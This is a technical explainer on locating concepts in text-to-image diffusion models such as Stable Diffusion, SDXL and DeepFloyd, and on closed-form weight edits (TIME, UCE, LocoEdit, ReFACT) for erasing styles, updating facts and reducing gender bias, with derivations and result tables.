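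LocoGen searches only adjacent layers, which keeps the number of candidates small. With 70 layers and $m=3$, there are 68 windows, compared with 54,740 ways to choose any three layers. However, LocoGen cannot locate a concept that depends on two distant layers unless the window grows to include both and every layer between them. The value of $m$ also depends on the threshold, so "three layers control style" means that three layers were enough to pass the chosen threshold.

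The score for facts is better evidence than the score for styles and objects. A picture's match with "A house in the style of Van Gogh" falls when the style disappears, but it also falls when the house disappears or the whole picture degrades. A search for the lowest score could therefore pick the window that does the most damage. The score for facts rises when a picture looks more like Prince Charles, which damage alone is unlikely to cause.

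### Where the windows are

The table gives the first layer of each window, counting cross-attention layers from 0. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from the image generator Midjourney.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
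| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 22 | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | 3 (cat, Snoopy) | 12 (US president), 6 (British monarch) |

The windows in Stable Diffusion 1.5 are two layers wide. In SDXL, they are three layers wide for style and five for objects. For facts in SDXL, the paper's text gives three layers but a figure caption gives five. Three is more likely because the figure plots facts in the same panel as style. For style in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the text gives two layers but the caption gives three.

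The layer numbers for the smaller models are also ambiguous. An appendix numbers the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately, from 0 to 31, but numbers SDXL by whole layers, from 0 to 69. If the results for version 1.5 follow the appendix, "two layers from 8" means the two matrices of one layer on the U-Net's downsampling path. If they count whole layers, as the text suggests, it means two layers on the upsampling path. The window that starts at 7 in version 2.1 is evidence for whole layers, because in the matrix list it would start with one layer's value matrix and leave out that layer's key matrix.

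In SDXL, the objects window is on the downsampling path and the style window is on the upsampling path. Staniszewski and colleagues found the layers for lettering slightly after the style window, at layers 55, 56 and 57.

The locations in OpenJourney match those in Stable Diffusion 1.5 exactly, and Basu, Rezaei and colleagues take this to mean that the locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. But OpenJourney was fine-tuned from weights that already stored the concepts, so the match may only show that fine-tuning did not move them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is more informative, since its U-Net is similar to version 1.5's but its windows for objects and facts start in different places. The paper suggests that the different text encoder may be responsible, which seems reasonable, but the two models were also trained differently.

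In DeepFloyd, unlike the other models, no single window serves all the tested prompts for an attribute. Van Gogh and Monet have different windows, and so do the president and the monarch. The paper describes the location as dependent on the prompt, but its examples suggest that the location depends more on the particular artist or person than on the wording around the name. Three different Van Gogh prompts (a house, a tree and women working in a field) all point to layer 12.

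In DeepFloyd, lettering has a fixed location, unlike artistic style. Staniszewski and colleagues swapped prompts one layer at a time and found that layer 17 alone determines which word appears on a sign. They then gave this layer a prompt with both a different word and a different background. The new prompt changed the word but not the background. The picture's character overlap with the new word rose from 0.244 to 0.452, on a scale from 0 to 1, while its match with the original background stayed at 0.721. Lettering may have a fixed location because drawing any word is much the same task, whereas Van Gogh's and Monet's styles share less. This is only a guess, since lettering is the only fixed attribute in the comparison.

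Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also checked LocoGen with human raters. Five people looked at 132 pairs of images, 33 for each of four models. Each pair contained an ordinary image and one made with the prompt swap in the chosen layers, and the raters said the attribute had changed in 92.58% of cases. This rules out the possibility that CLIP scores fell without any visible effect. It does not show that the chosen window was better than its neighbours, because the raters saw only images from chosen windows, and an image that lost its style through general damage could also count as changed.

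### Why cross-attention fails one test and passes the other

In the traces of Stable Diffusion 1.4, restoring a single cross-attention layer almost never brought a concept back. In version 1.5, which has the same architecture, changing the prompt in two cross-attention layers removed a style. These results are compatible because restoration tests whether one layer is enough to bring a concept back, while changing the prompt tests whether a few layers are needed to produce it.

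Style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 appears to need several layers at once, as "Prize" does in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. After the swap, 14 of the 16 cross-attention layers still receive "Van Gogh", but they cannot produce the style without the other two.

A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because if two separate windows can each supply a concept, swapping the prompt in only one of them leaves the picture unchanged. Objects require five layers in SDXL, which might be a sign of this redundancy.

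The facts experiments complicate this account. In them, the window of cross-attention layers receives "Prince Charles" while every other layer receives "The British Monarch", and the new face appears. A few cross-attention layers are therefore enough to add something to a picture, which is closer to what restoration tests. The lettering results are similar, and in DeepFloyd a single layer was enough. So the direction of the test cannot be the only reason cross-attention did so badly in the traces.

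The input to the other cross-attention layers also matters. In a trace, those layers receive random noise in place of the name, while a prompt swap gives every layer a sensible description. Given a sensible description, the layers outside the window may still allow a monarch with a different face, but noise could change the picture completely. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs of real prompts over added noise for related reasons. Real prompts usually keep a network closer to its normal operation, and they let the experimenter vary one property while holding the others fixed.

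For styles, a reverse swap would distinguish between these explanations by giving "Van Gogh" only to layers 8 and 9 and the neutral prompt to all the others. If the style appeared, the two layers together would be enough to produce it, and the earlier traces would have failed either because they restored one layer at a time or because of the noise.

*SAeUron* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into more interpretable features) to remove concepts, tried a third intervention: bypassing one cross-attention block at a time, so that activations passed through unchanged. Bypassing one block removed the style almost entirely, while objects degraded the most when a different block was bypassed, though they remained visible.

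In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the style block contains cross-attention layer 9, which is in LocoGen's style window if the numbers count whole layers. The object block contains layer 8, which LocoGen also assigns to style, so the two methods agree on style but not on objects. They also remove slightly different things, because each block contains self-attention and feedforward layers as well as the cross-attention layer.

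### Choices the prompt leaves open

Swapping prompts can only locate attributes that a prompt names. The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender, for example, so the model has to determine it. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the layers involved in such choices. They generated many images from one prompt that left an attribute open and used a classifier to label each image, for example as male or female. For every layer and time step, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the layer's activations.

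In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes generally did better on activations taken after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, with a peak near the middle of the U-Net. A probe can show that a layer's activations contain information about gender, but not that the layer determined the gender. Self-attention output represents the image in progress, so a probe may just be detecting the gender of a partly generated face.

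To test whether self-attention can control gender, Zaleska and colleagues shifted the activations of two to four selected self-attention layers along the direction that the probe had learned. Their measure of gender imbalance, the distance between the target proportions and the actual ones, fell from 0.564 to 0.087. If the target is an even split, this is a drop from about 90% of one gender to about 56%. Another method, DiffLens, did slightly better at 0.046, so these may not be the best layers to change. Still, the result shows that changing self-attention can steer a choice that the prompt leaves open. LocoGen would never find these layers because it tests only cross-attention.

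### Down to single neurons

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues tested whether a style depends on a few neurons within the style window of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A neuron here is one coordinate of the vector that a key or value matrix produces from a token. They collected prompts with and without an artist's style, took the vector of the last subject token from each, and multiplied it by the matrix. For each neuron, they computed a z-score, which measures how far apart the two groups are relative to the variation within them. They ranked the neurons by the size of this score and switched off the top ones while the model generated a picture.

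Switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 neurons (about 4% to 8%) removed the style. For all five artists tested, Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Salvador Dalí and the contemporary artist Greg Rutkowski, the pictures matched the phrase "style of" plus the artist's name less well. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also lowered image quality, which the paper attributes to some of these neurons also carrying information about other visual attributes.

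Basu, Rezaei and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a style can be even more local than a layer. The quality loss complicates that conclusion, since removing neurons devoted to Van Gogh alone should not harm anything else. The selection method also offers a simpler explanation for the style's removal. It picks the neurons where "Van Gogh" differs most consistently from a neutral prompt, so switching them off erases much of the signal that distinguishes the two prompts, regardless of where the model stores the ability to paint in that style. Their chart compares 30, 50 and 100 selected neurons with a full prompt swap, but omits a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

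Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for caution in *Finding Dori*. They found that switching off selected neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.4 stopped the usual prompts from reproducing memorized training images, but specially optimized text vectors could still reproduce them.

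## How does a closed-form edit of cross-attention work?

A prompt swap changes the text that a few cross-attention layers receive, but only for one image. A closed-form edit makes a similar change permanent by rewriting the layers' key and value matrices so that "roses", for example, produces nearly the same keys and values that "blue roses" produced before. Orgad and colleagues introduced this kind of edit in 2023 as TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing). Two later methods, UCE and LocoEdit, solve almost the same equation but differ in what they protect and which layers they change.

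### Why the key and value matrices

In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, $W_K$ and $W_V$ receive only the prompt's token vectors, which stay the same at every denoising step. An editor can therefore solve for each matrix once, and the change applies at every step.

*FADE* (2026), a method for removing concepts from the video generator Wan2.1, explains why the neighboring matrices don't offer the same access to the text. The query matrix $W_Q$ multiplies visual features, so changing it disturbs every prompt, including harmless ones. Self-attention matrices never receive the text, and the feedforward layers receive a mixture dominated by visual content.

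The key and value matrices are also plain linear maps, which makes an exact formula possible. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* rules out closed-form edits of the U-Net layers that causal tracing picked out, because those layers contain nonlinear steps. TIME solves for each matrix independently and edits all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

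A closed-form edit of cross-attention depends on the model's architecture. Kumar, Joly and colleagues point out in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX update the text vectors at every layer, so an editor of those models has no single fixed set of vectors to work with.

### From "roses" to "blue roses"

TIME needs a source prompt that leaves a detail unspecified ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt that specifies it ("a pack of blue roses"). For each token vector $c_i$ in the source, TIME takes the vector $c_i^*$ of the same word in the destination and multiplies it by the old matrix to get $v_i^* = Wc_i^*$. TIME discards the vector for "blue" because the source has no matching word. The edit still captures the color because "blue" comes before "roses", so CLIP's vector for "roses" already encodes it.

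The new matrix $W'$ should send each source vector close to its target without straying far from $W$. TIME therefore minimizes

$$\sum_i \|W'c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W' - W\|^2,$$

where the second norm adds up the squared changes to all entries of the matrix and $\lambda > 0$ sets how much they cost. $W_K$ and $W_V$ each get their own copy of this problem. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

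$$\sum_i (W'c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \lambda\,(W' - W) = 0.$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W'$ gives

$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists, since $\lambda I$ is positive definite and the terms $c_i c_i^\top$ cannot cancel any of it. The solution is easier to interpret as a change to the old matrix:

$$W' - W = \Big(\sum_i (v_i^* - Wc_i)\,c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

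For a single token, $c^\top(\lambda I + cc^\top) = (\lambda + \|c\|^2)\,c^\top$, so the inverse reduces to division by a number:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wc)\,c^\top}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}.$$

This is a rank-one edit.

A whole prompt is similar to this simple case because, among its words, only "roses" contributes a change. The words "a", "pack" and "of" come before "blue", so CLIP gives them identical vectors in both prompts, and their differences $v_i^* - Wc_i$ are zero. These three words appear only in the inverted matrix, where they make the edit less likely to disturb them. TIME also adds versions of both prompts that begin with "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of", which brings the number of contributing "roses" vectors to four.

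The single-token formula also predicts the edit's side effects. The output for $c$ moves a fraction $\|c\|^2/(\lambda + \|c\|^2)$ of the way to its target. The output for any other vector $n$ changes by $(c\cdot n)/(\lambda + \|c\|^2)$ times the difference $v^* - Wc$, so the side effect on $n$ depends on its overlap with $c$.

Take a matrix small enough to check by hand. Let $W$ be the 2 × 2 identity, which returns every vector unchanged, and let $c = (1, 0)$, $v^* = (0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The difference $v^* - Wc$ is $(-1, 1)$ and the denominator is 1.1, so

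$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix sends $c$ to about $(0.09, 0.91)$, which is 91% of the way to the target. It also moves a neighbor, $n = (0.8, 0.6)$, that should stay where it is. The neighbor's overlap with $c$ is 0.8, so it moves by $0.8/1.1$, or 73%, of the same difference and ends up at $(0.07, 1.33)$. Raising $\lambda$ would not help much, because it shrinks both movements by the same factor, so the neighbor always moves 80% as far as $c$ does.

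### Green dogs and female CEOs

Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on TIMED, a dataset they built with 147 edits such as "A dog" to "A green dog". Each edit comes with five related prompts that should change too ("A puppy", "A chihuahua") and five neighboring ones that should not ("A cat", "A wolf"). They first dropped 43 edits because Stable Diffusion 1.4 often failed to draw the altered version even when prompted for it explicitly. They then generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP to classify whether each image fitted the original or the altered description better.

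The results for the remaining 104 entries were:

| Share of images as desired | Unedited model | Unedited model with explicit request | After TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt (efficacy) | 10.5% | 98.1% | 88.1% |
| Related prompts (generality) | 12.3% | 94.7% | 69.0% |
| Neighboring prompts (specificity) | 90.1% | 90.1% | 68.3% |

The edit works well on its own prompt and fairly well on related ones, but the share of images of neighboring concepts with the wrong attribute roughly triples, from about 10% to 32%. General measures of quality don't capture this. On everyday captions, the CLIP score fell only from 31.24 to 30.88, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, improved from 12.67 to 12.10 (lower is better). Few of those captions relate to the edited concept, so they would rarely expose an error such as cats turning green.

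Orgad and colleagues varied $\lambda$ over seven orders of magnitude on a validation set of eight entries. Values between 0.01 and 10 made little difference, but at 100,000 generality fell from 67.8% to 33.1% and specificity rose from 65.4% to 74.5%. This fits the formula if $\|c\|^2$ is far above 10 for a typical token vector $c$, because $\lambda$ matters only once it is comparable with $\|c\|^2$. Editing the value matrices alone gave 59.8% generality and 69.4% specificity, so most of the effect came from changing what the tokens pass on rather than where the image attends.

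Fine-tuning the text encoder toward the same targets took ten minutes. Its best harmonic mean of generality and specificity on the same validation set was 52.1%, compared with 66.6% for TIME.

TIME can only reassign what the model can already draw, because its targets come from the old matrices. Its success on an edit correlated strongly (0.73) with how well the unedited model handled the explicit request.

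Orgad and colleagues also tried a more practical test, reducing gender bias. Stable Diffusion drew women in 4% of its pictures of CEOs and 99% of its pictures of housekeepers. For each of 35 professions, they edited the plain prompt toward the rarer gender ("A CEO" toward "A female CEO"). They wanted only a partial edit, so they searched for a separate $\lambda$ for each profession until a validation prompt gave roughly equal numbers of women and men. The value was 60,000 for CEOs and 0.01 for housekeepers, because housekeepers needed almost the full edit.

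The imbalance for a profession is $|F - 50|/50$, where $F$ is the percentage of women. Its average over the professions fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Adding "male" or "female" at random to each prompt gave 0.142, so even an ideal method would probably not have reached zero with so few images. Farmers went from 2.4% women to 49.6%, but teachers overshot, going from 84.8% to 35.2%. One difficulty is that the balance depends on the prompt's wording. Before any edit, "A painting of a baker" gave 36% women and "a baker in the workplace" gave 76%.

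Making many edits at once exposed the weakness shown in the small example. When Orgad and colleagues edited all the professions together, the imbalance fell only to 0.48, because the edit that made software developers more often female also made CEOs more often female. With 82 TIMED edits in one model, efficacy held at 89% but specificity dropped to 47%.

### A list of things to keep

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dealt with this interference by telling the formula what to protect. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit, with vectors $c_i$ and targets $v_i^*$, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, with vectors $n_j$. It minimizes

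$$\sum_{i \in E} \|W'c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \|W'n_j - Wn_j\|^2.$$

The second sum penalizes any change in the output for a listed concept. TIME's penalty treats all directions alike, while this one is heavy where the listed concepts lie and absent elsewhere. Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the old matrix as before gives

$$W' - W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} (v_i^* - Wc_i)\,c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} n_j n_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

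The preserved concepts contribute nothing to the first factor, because the matrix already produces their targets, so they affect the edit only through the inverse. The inverse exists only if all the vectors together span the embedding space, and a short list of concepts does not. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add every coordinate axis to the preserved concepts, which adds an identity matrix to the sum being inverted. UCE reduces to TIME when that identity is scaled by $\lambda$ and there are no other concepts to preserve.

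In the small example, keep the regularizer of 0.1 and put $n$ on the list. The matrix to invert becomes

$$0.1\,I + cc^\top + nn^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.74 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.46 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.19 & 0.84 \\ 0.81 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $c$ goes to $(0.19, 0.81)$ and $n$ only to $(0.66, 0.74)$. The neighbor moves 14% of the full difference instead of 73%, but $c$ gets 81% of the way instead of 91%. The solution is a compromise because moving $c$ and keeping $n$ in place are both penalties. Later methods can hold listed concepts exactly in place.

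A second drawback of the preservation list is that it can change the outputs for vectors that are not on it. The row vector of the edit has turned from $(0.91, 0)$ to $(0.81, -0.84)$, nearly at right angles to $n$. As a result, the new matrix sends $(0, 1)$, which is not on the list and which the plain edit left alone, to $(0.84, 0.16)$. In two dimensions, only one line is at right angles to $n$, so the edit cannot avoid $(0, 1)$ as well. Real token vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid such side effects, but a preservation list still protects only the vectors someone chose to include and any that happen to lie close to them.

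UCE edits the last token of a concept's name, and the target depends on the purpose. To erase an artist, the editor sends the name to the old output for something generic, such as "art". To moderate a concept such as nudity, the target is the old output for an empty prompt. Debiasing uses a mixture,

$$v^* = W(c + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p),$$

where $c$ is the profession, the $a$'s are attributes such as "male" and "female", and the $\alpha$'s are weights. No formula supplies these weights. The algorithm generates test images, has CLIP count the attributes, adjusts the weights and edits again. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the desired ratio, it moves to the preservation list so that later edits do not upset it. As in ROME, only the final write to the matrix has a closed form.

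### What UCE erased and what it left

Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists' names, erased some and preserved the rest. They then measured image quality on everyday captions. LPIPS in the table is a learned measure of how different two images look, applied here to images that the original and edited models generated from the same prompt and starting noise.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
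|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

The model still draws ordinary scenes well after up to about 100 artists are erased, but by 500 it is broken. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images at all. The equation could also explain the damage, because the list of preserved concepts contained artists, and only the weak identity term protected everyday subjects such as buses and kitchens. Having too few preserved names is probably not the full explanation, since in another test a list of 500 kept other artists nearly unchanged while the edit erased ten.

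The edit worked better on objects. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten classes from an image-recognition dataset one at a time, with no preservation list. On average, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on the erased object and rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, on the other nine. With the fine-tuning method ESD-u, accuracy was 12.6% on the erased object and 63.2% on the others. These results don't necessarily contradict TIME's poor specificity, because the tests differ. TIMED checks what happens to cats after an edit to dogs, whereas the classes in this test include French horns, parachutes and a fish called the tench, whose names presumably overlap little.

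Gandikota and colleagues compared several versions on gender balance across 35 professions, using nearly the same measure of imbalance. The unedited model scored 0.67, TIME 0.44, TIME with a preservation list 0.31, and UCE with its adjustable weights 0.22. The list therefore accounts for somewhat more of UCE's advantage over TIME than the weight adjustment does. Some edits failed despite the better averages. For example, the score for counselors rose from 0.06, which is almost even, to 0.40.

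The group also edited for race, but judged the results only by eye because they considered automatic classification too unreliable. They warn that biases compound. For example, 96 of 100 pictures of "a native american person" showed men, so more pictures of Native American doctors would probably mean more pictures of men.

UCE was weakest at moderation. On 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate images, its "nudity" edit reduced the number of images that a detector flagged as nude by 49%. ESD-u, which fine-tunes everything except cross-attention, reduced it by 64% but changed ordinary pictures about twice as much (an LPIPS of 0.23 against 0.12). A variant of ESD that fine-tunes only cross-attention did about as well as UCE, which suggests that the limit comes from editing only cross-attention rather than from the closed form. Based on the formula, one reason may be that an edit written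 for the word "nudity" affects other wordings only to the extent that their token vectors overlap with that word's.

All three kinds of edit can also be combined in one model. A model edited to erase artists, debias professions and moderate content had an average gender imbalance of 0.27 and produced 58% fewer flagged images. That reduction was larger than with the nudity edit alone, perhaps because the combined edit also covered other sensitive concepts.

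These results come from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, report that UCE barely erases Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL. The CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts fell only from 33.81 to 33.56, and CLIP still detected the style in 86% of images. They attribute this to the model's size. Its key and value matrices have 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in version 1.5, so the edit is spread more thinly.

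Size alone cannot be the reason, because the formula brings $Wc$ nearly to its target in a matrix of any size, as long as $\lambda$ is small and the preservation list does not conflict with the edit. XL also passes a summary vector of the prompt to its U-Net outside cross-attention, and UCE does not change that vector. This may contribute, but it is not the full explanation, because Novello and Tonello's own method, SPACE, edits only cross-attention and lowers the score to 30.00. SPACE forces most entries of the matrices to zero and is less selective. After it erased Van Gogh, CLIP detected Picasso's style in only 58% of Picasso pictures, down from 100%.

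### The same edit in a few layers

TIME and UCE change every cross-attention layer. LocoEdit, from *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, changes only the window that LocoGen's prompt swaps have picked out. The equation itself is TIME's:

$$W_l' = \Big(\lambda W_l + \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_l c_i^*\, c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \quad \text{for each layer } l \text{ in the window.}$$

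TIME sums over the tokens of one prompt, while LocoEdit sums over $N$ prompts and uses only the last subject token from each. For the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh", $c_i$ is the vector for "Gogh" and $c_i^*$ is the vector for the last word of the replacement, "painting". LocoEdit has no preservation list. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for all models. The vectors for "Gogh" in different prompts are probably similar, so the resulting change should be close to rank one.

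The edit lowered CLIP scores for styles and objects and raised them for updated facts in four of the five models. For styles, the drop was largest in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its relative OpenJourney and smaller in 2.1 and XL. Scores for unrelated prompts changed little, with the average over 320 ordinary prompts falling from 30.04 to 29.99 after a style edit and to 29.40 after an object edit. Limiting an edit to a few layers limits the harm it can do, but limited harm alone does not show that the chosen layers are the right ones.

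In DeepFloyd, the edit failed and the pictures became incoherent. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the T5 encoder, in which later words also carry information about the artist, so changing the response to one token is not enough. That would explain why a Van Gogh style might survive the edit, but it explains incoherent pictures less well. One would expect those if the edited vector overlapped strongly with the vectors of many other words, though the paper does not measure this.

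### The formulas next to ROME's

All of these edits can take the same form as the one Meng and colleagues used on GPT. For a single concept, let $C = \lambda I + \sum_j n_j n_j^\top$ be the part of UCE's inverted matrix that stands for everything to be left alone. UCE's edit is then

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wc)\,(C^{-1}c)^\top}{1 + c^\top C^{-1}c}.$$

ROME's edit, with the key written as $c$, is the same expression without the 1 in the denominator. The 1 appears because UCE penalizes the difference between $W'c$ and $v^*$, whereas ROME imposes $W'c = v^*$ as a hard constraint. Without the 1, the small example would send $c$ to exactly $(0, 1)$ and $n$ to $(0.63, 0.77)$, slightly further off than with UCE. Because of the constraint, the scale of $C$ also cancels in ROME's edit. It does not cancel in UCE's, so listing every preserved concept ten times would weaken the edit.

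What fills $C$ matters more:

| Method | Matrix edited | What stands in for the key covariance | New association |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One MLP matrix | Keys from a sample of Wikipedia text | Hard constraint |
| TIME | $W_K$, $W_V$ in all cross-attention layers | $\lambda I$ | Penalty |
| UCE | $W_K$, $W_V$ in all cross-attention layers | Listed concepts plus an identity term | Penalty |
| LocoEdit | $W_K$, $W_V$ in a few cross-attention layers | $\lambda I$ | Penalty |

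ROME measures which directions the model's existing memories use, while TIME and LocoEdit in effect assume that the memories use all directions equally. Gandikota and colleagues interpret the identity matrix as a stand-in for the covariance of a large vocabulary of concepts. That would be accurate only if word vectors were spread evenly, and the spillover from dogs to cats gives reason to doubt that they are. UCE replaces part of the assumption with a hand-written list. The target is easier to find in the image edits. ROME has to search for $v^*$ by gradient descent, but TIME and LocoEdit can compute it from the old matrix because another prompt already produces what the editor wants.

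Whether the new association is a constraint or a penalty seems to make little difference in practice, at least for single edits. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) compared ROME, which uses a constraint, with MEMIT, a successor that uses a penalty and can write many facts at once. MEMIT's formula is the same as UCE's, except that it uses the covariance of sampled text instead of the list. When each method edited one layer of GPT-2 XL, the new fact carried over to paraphrases in 97.9% of cases with both, and neighboring facts survived in 75.3% of cases with ROME and 75.2% with MEMIT. In Llama 2, ROME did somewhat better on paraphrases (96.7% against 91.7%) and slightly worse on neighboring facts.

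Recent work on image models has kept the equation but changed the matrix it inverts. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) maps every erased concept to the old output for an empty prompt, much as UCE's moderation does. Its inverted matrix contains the erased concepts, the preserved concepts and an identity term. It also adds the covariance of the perturbations that a search used to find weak spots in the embedding space.

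## How does a closed-form edit of the text encoder work?

ReFACT and DiffQuickFix, both from 2023, edit the text encoder so that it produces a different vector for a word such as "Gogh", and the U-Net needs no edit. Each method rewrites a single matrix in CLIP. ReFACT rewrites one in an MLP, and DiffQuickFix rewrites one in the first self-attention layer. TIME, UCE and LocoEdit instead leave the encoder unchanged and edit the cross-attention layers to respond differently to its usual vector.

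### ROME with a new target

Arad and colleagues built ReFACT by adapting ROME to CLIP. Each edit takes three texts: the prompt to edit ("The President of the United States"), the old answer ("Donald Trump") and the new one ("Joe Biden"). The edit uses ROME's rank-one formula to change the second matrix of one MLP, which adds one association from a key $k_*$ to a value $v_*$.

The key is taken at the last subject token, here "States", and averaged over prompts such as "An image of the President of the United States". As in ROME, the key covariance $C$ comes from a sample of Wikipedia text, although CLIP was trained on image captions.

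ROME's way of finding the value doesn't work here, because it searches for a value that makes GPT predict the new object as the next word, and CLIP's text encoder doesn't predict words. CLIP's training appends an end-of-text token to every caption and pulls that token's vector toward the vector of the matching image. Because each token can attend only to earlier ones, the end-of-text token gathers information from the whole prompt. ReFACT therefore looks for a value that moves the end-of-text vector of "The President of the United States" toward that of "Joe Biden".

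Write $E(x)$ for the end-of-text vector of a text $x$, and $E_v(s)$ for that of the edit prompt $s$ when the vector $v$ replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. ReFACT chooses

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \frac{\exp d(E_v(s), E(x_1))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp d(E_v(s), E(x_j))},$$

where $d$ is the Euclidean distance, $x_1$ is the new answer, and the other $x_j$ are contrastive examples: the old answer and unrelated captions such as "A cat". The fraction shrinks as the prompt moves toward "Joe Biden" and away from the rest. Minimizing the distance to the new answer alone worked less well. The search uses 20 contrastive examples and at most 100 steps, and it stops early once the target's probability reaches 0.99. (A probability that rises as the target gets closer implies minus signs in the exponents, so the code probably differs slightly from the printed formula.)

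This objective measures only one of the vectors that the U-Net receives. The edit still changes the picture, presumably because the other tokens after "States", including the padding, also attend to the changed position.

The target could also be a photograph, since CLIP maps images and texts into the same space. Arad and colleagues tried this and got worse results. After they edited "A doctor" toward one image of a female doctor, the generated pictures shared her haircut, skin color and pose as well as her gender.

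An edit takes up to two minutes on one graphics card, nearly all of it presumably for the search, since only the final write has a closed form. It changes 0.24% of the model's parameters, compared with 1.95% for TIME. (The 2.2% that Orgad and colleagues report for TIME evidently counts only the U-Net.)

### Which layer to edit

Arad and colleagues chose the layer without causal tracing. They edited the MLP in each of the first eleven blocks (0 to 10) and compared the results on small validation sets. They probably left out the twelfth block because its MLP comes after the encoder's last attention layer. A change there at "States" could not reach the end-of-text token, so every candidate for $v_*$ would give the same result at that token and the search could not choose among them.

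The edit worked at every layer they tried. On the TIMED dataset, the geometric mean of generality and specificity ranged from 0.761 in layer 1 to 0.817 in layer 9, with layer 10 within 0.001 of the best and layer 2 at 0.810. On their own dataset, it ranged from 0.878 in layer 5 to 0.955 in layer 7. They used layer 9 for TIMED and layer 7 for their own dataset, but each validation set had only about ten entries, too few to show that these layers are the best.

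Facial expressions were an exception to the preference for higher layers. Arad and colleagues edited one layer at a time to add six emotions, such as anger and surprise, to pictures of doctors, and generated 50 images per emotion. The expressions were clearest after edits to the lower layers and faded as the edits moved to higher ones. They conclude that emotions are encoded more in the lower layers.

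### ReFACT against TIME

TIMED mostly covers attributes, such as the color of roses. Arad and colleagues wrote the Roles and Appearances Dataset (RoAD), with 100 edits, to test facts about people and things. A role edit changes who fills a position ("The Prince of Wales" from Prince Charles to Prince William), and the model should still draw the previous holder when the prompt names him. An appearance edit replaces one thing with another, such as an apple with an avocado. Like TIMED, RoAD tests each edit on five related and five neighboring prompts.

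The table gives the share of images as desired. The unedited model has an FID of 12.67.

| Dataset | Method | Edited prompt | Related prompts | Neighboring prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 12.10 |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% | 12.48 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% | 17.56 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% | 12.47 |

The TIMED rows are the fairer comparison. There, ReFACT spreads an edit to related prompts far better than TIME does, but it protects neighbors only slightly better, and about a fifth of the neighboring images still come out wrong. (TIME's scores differ a little from those in its own paper, probably because a different CLIP model judged the images.)

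TIME is at a disadvantage on RoAD because it matches words that the old and new prompts share, and some RoAD entries, such as "Apple" and "Avocado", have no words in common. For these entries, Arad and colleagues let TIME edit only the padding tokens. They also tried variants closer to ReFACT, including one that maps directly to the new prompt, but none beat the original adaptation.

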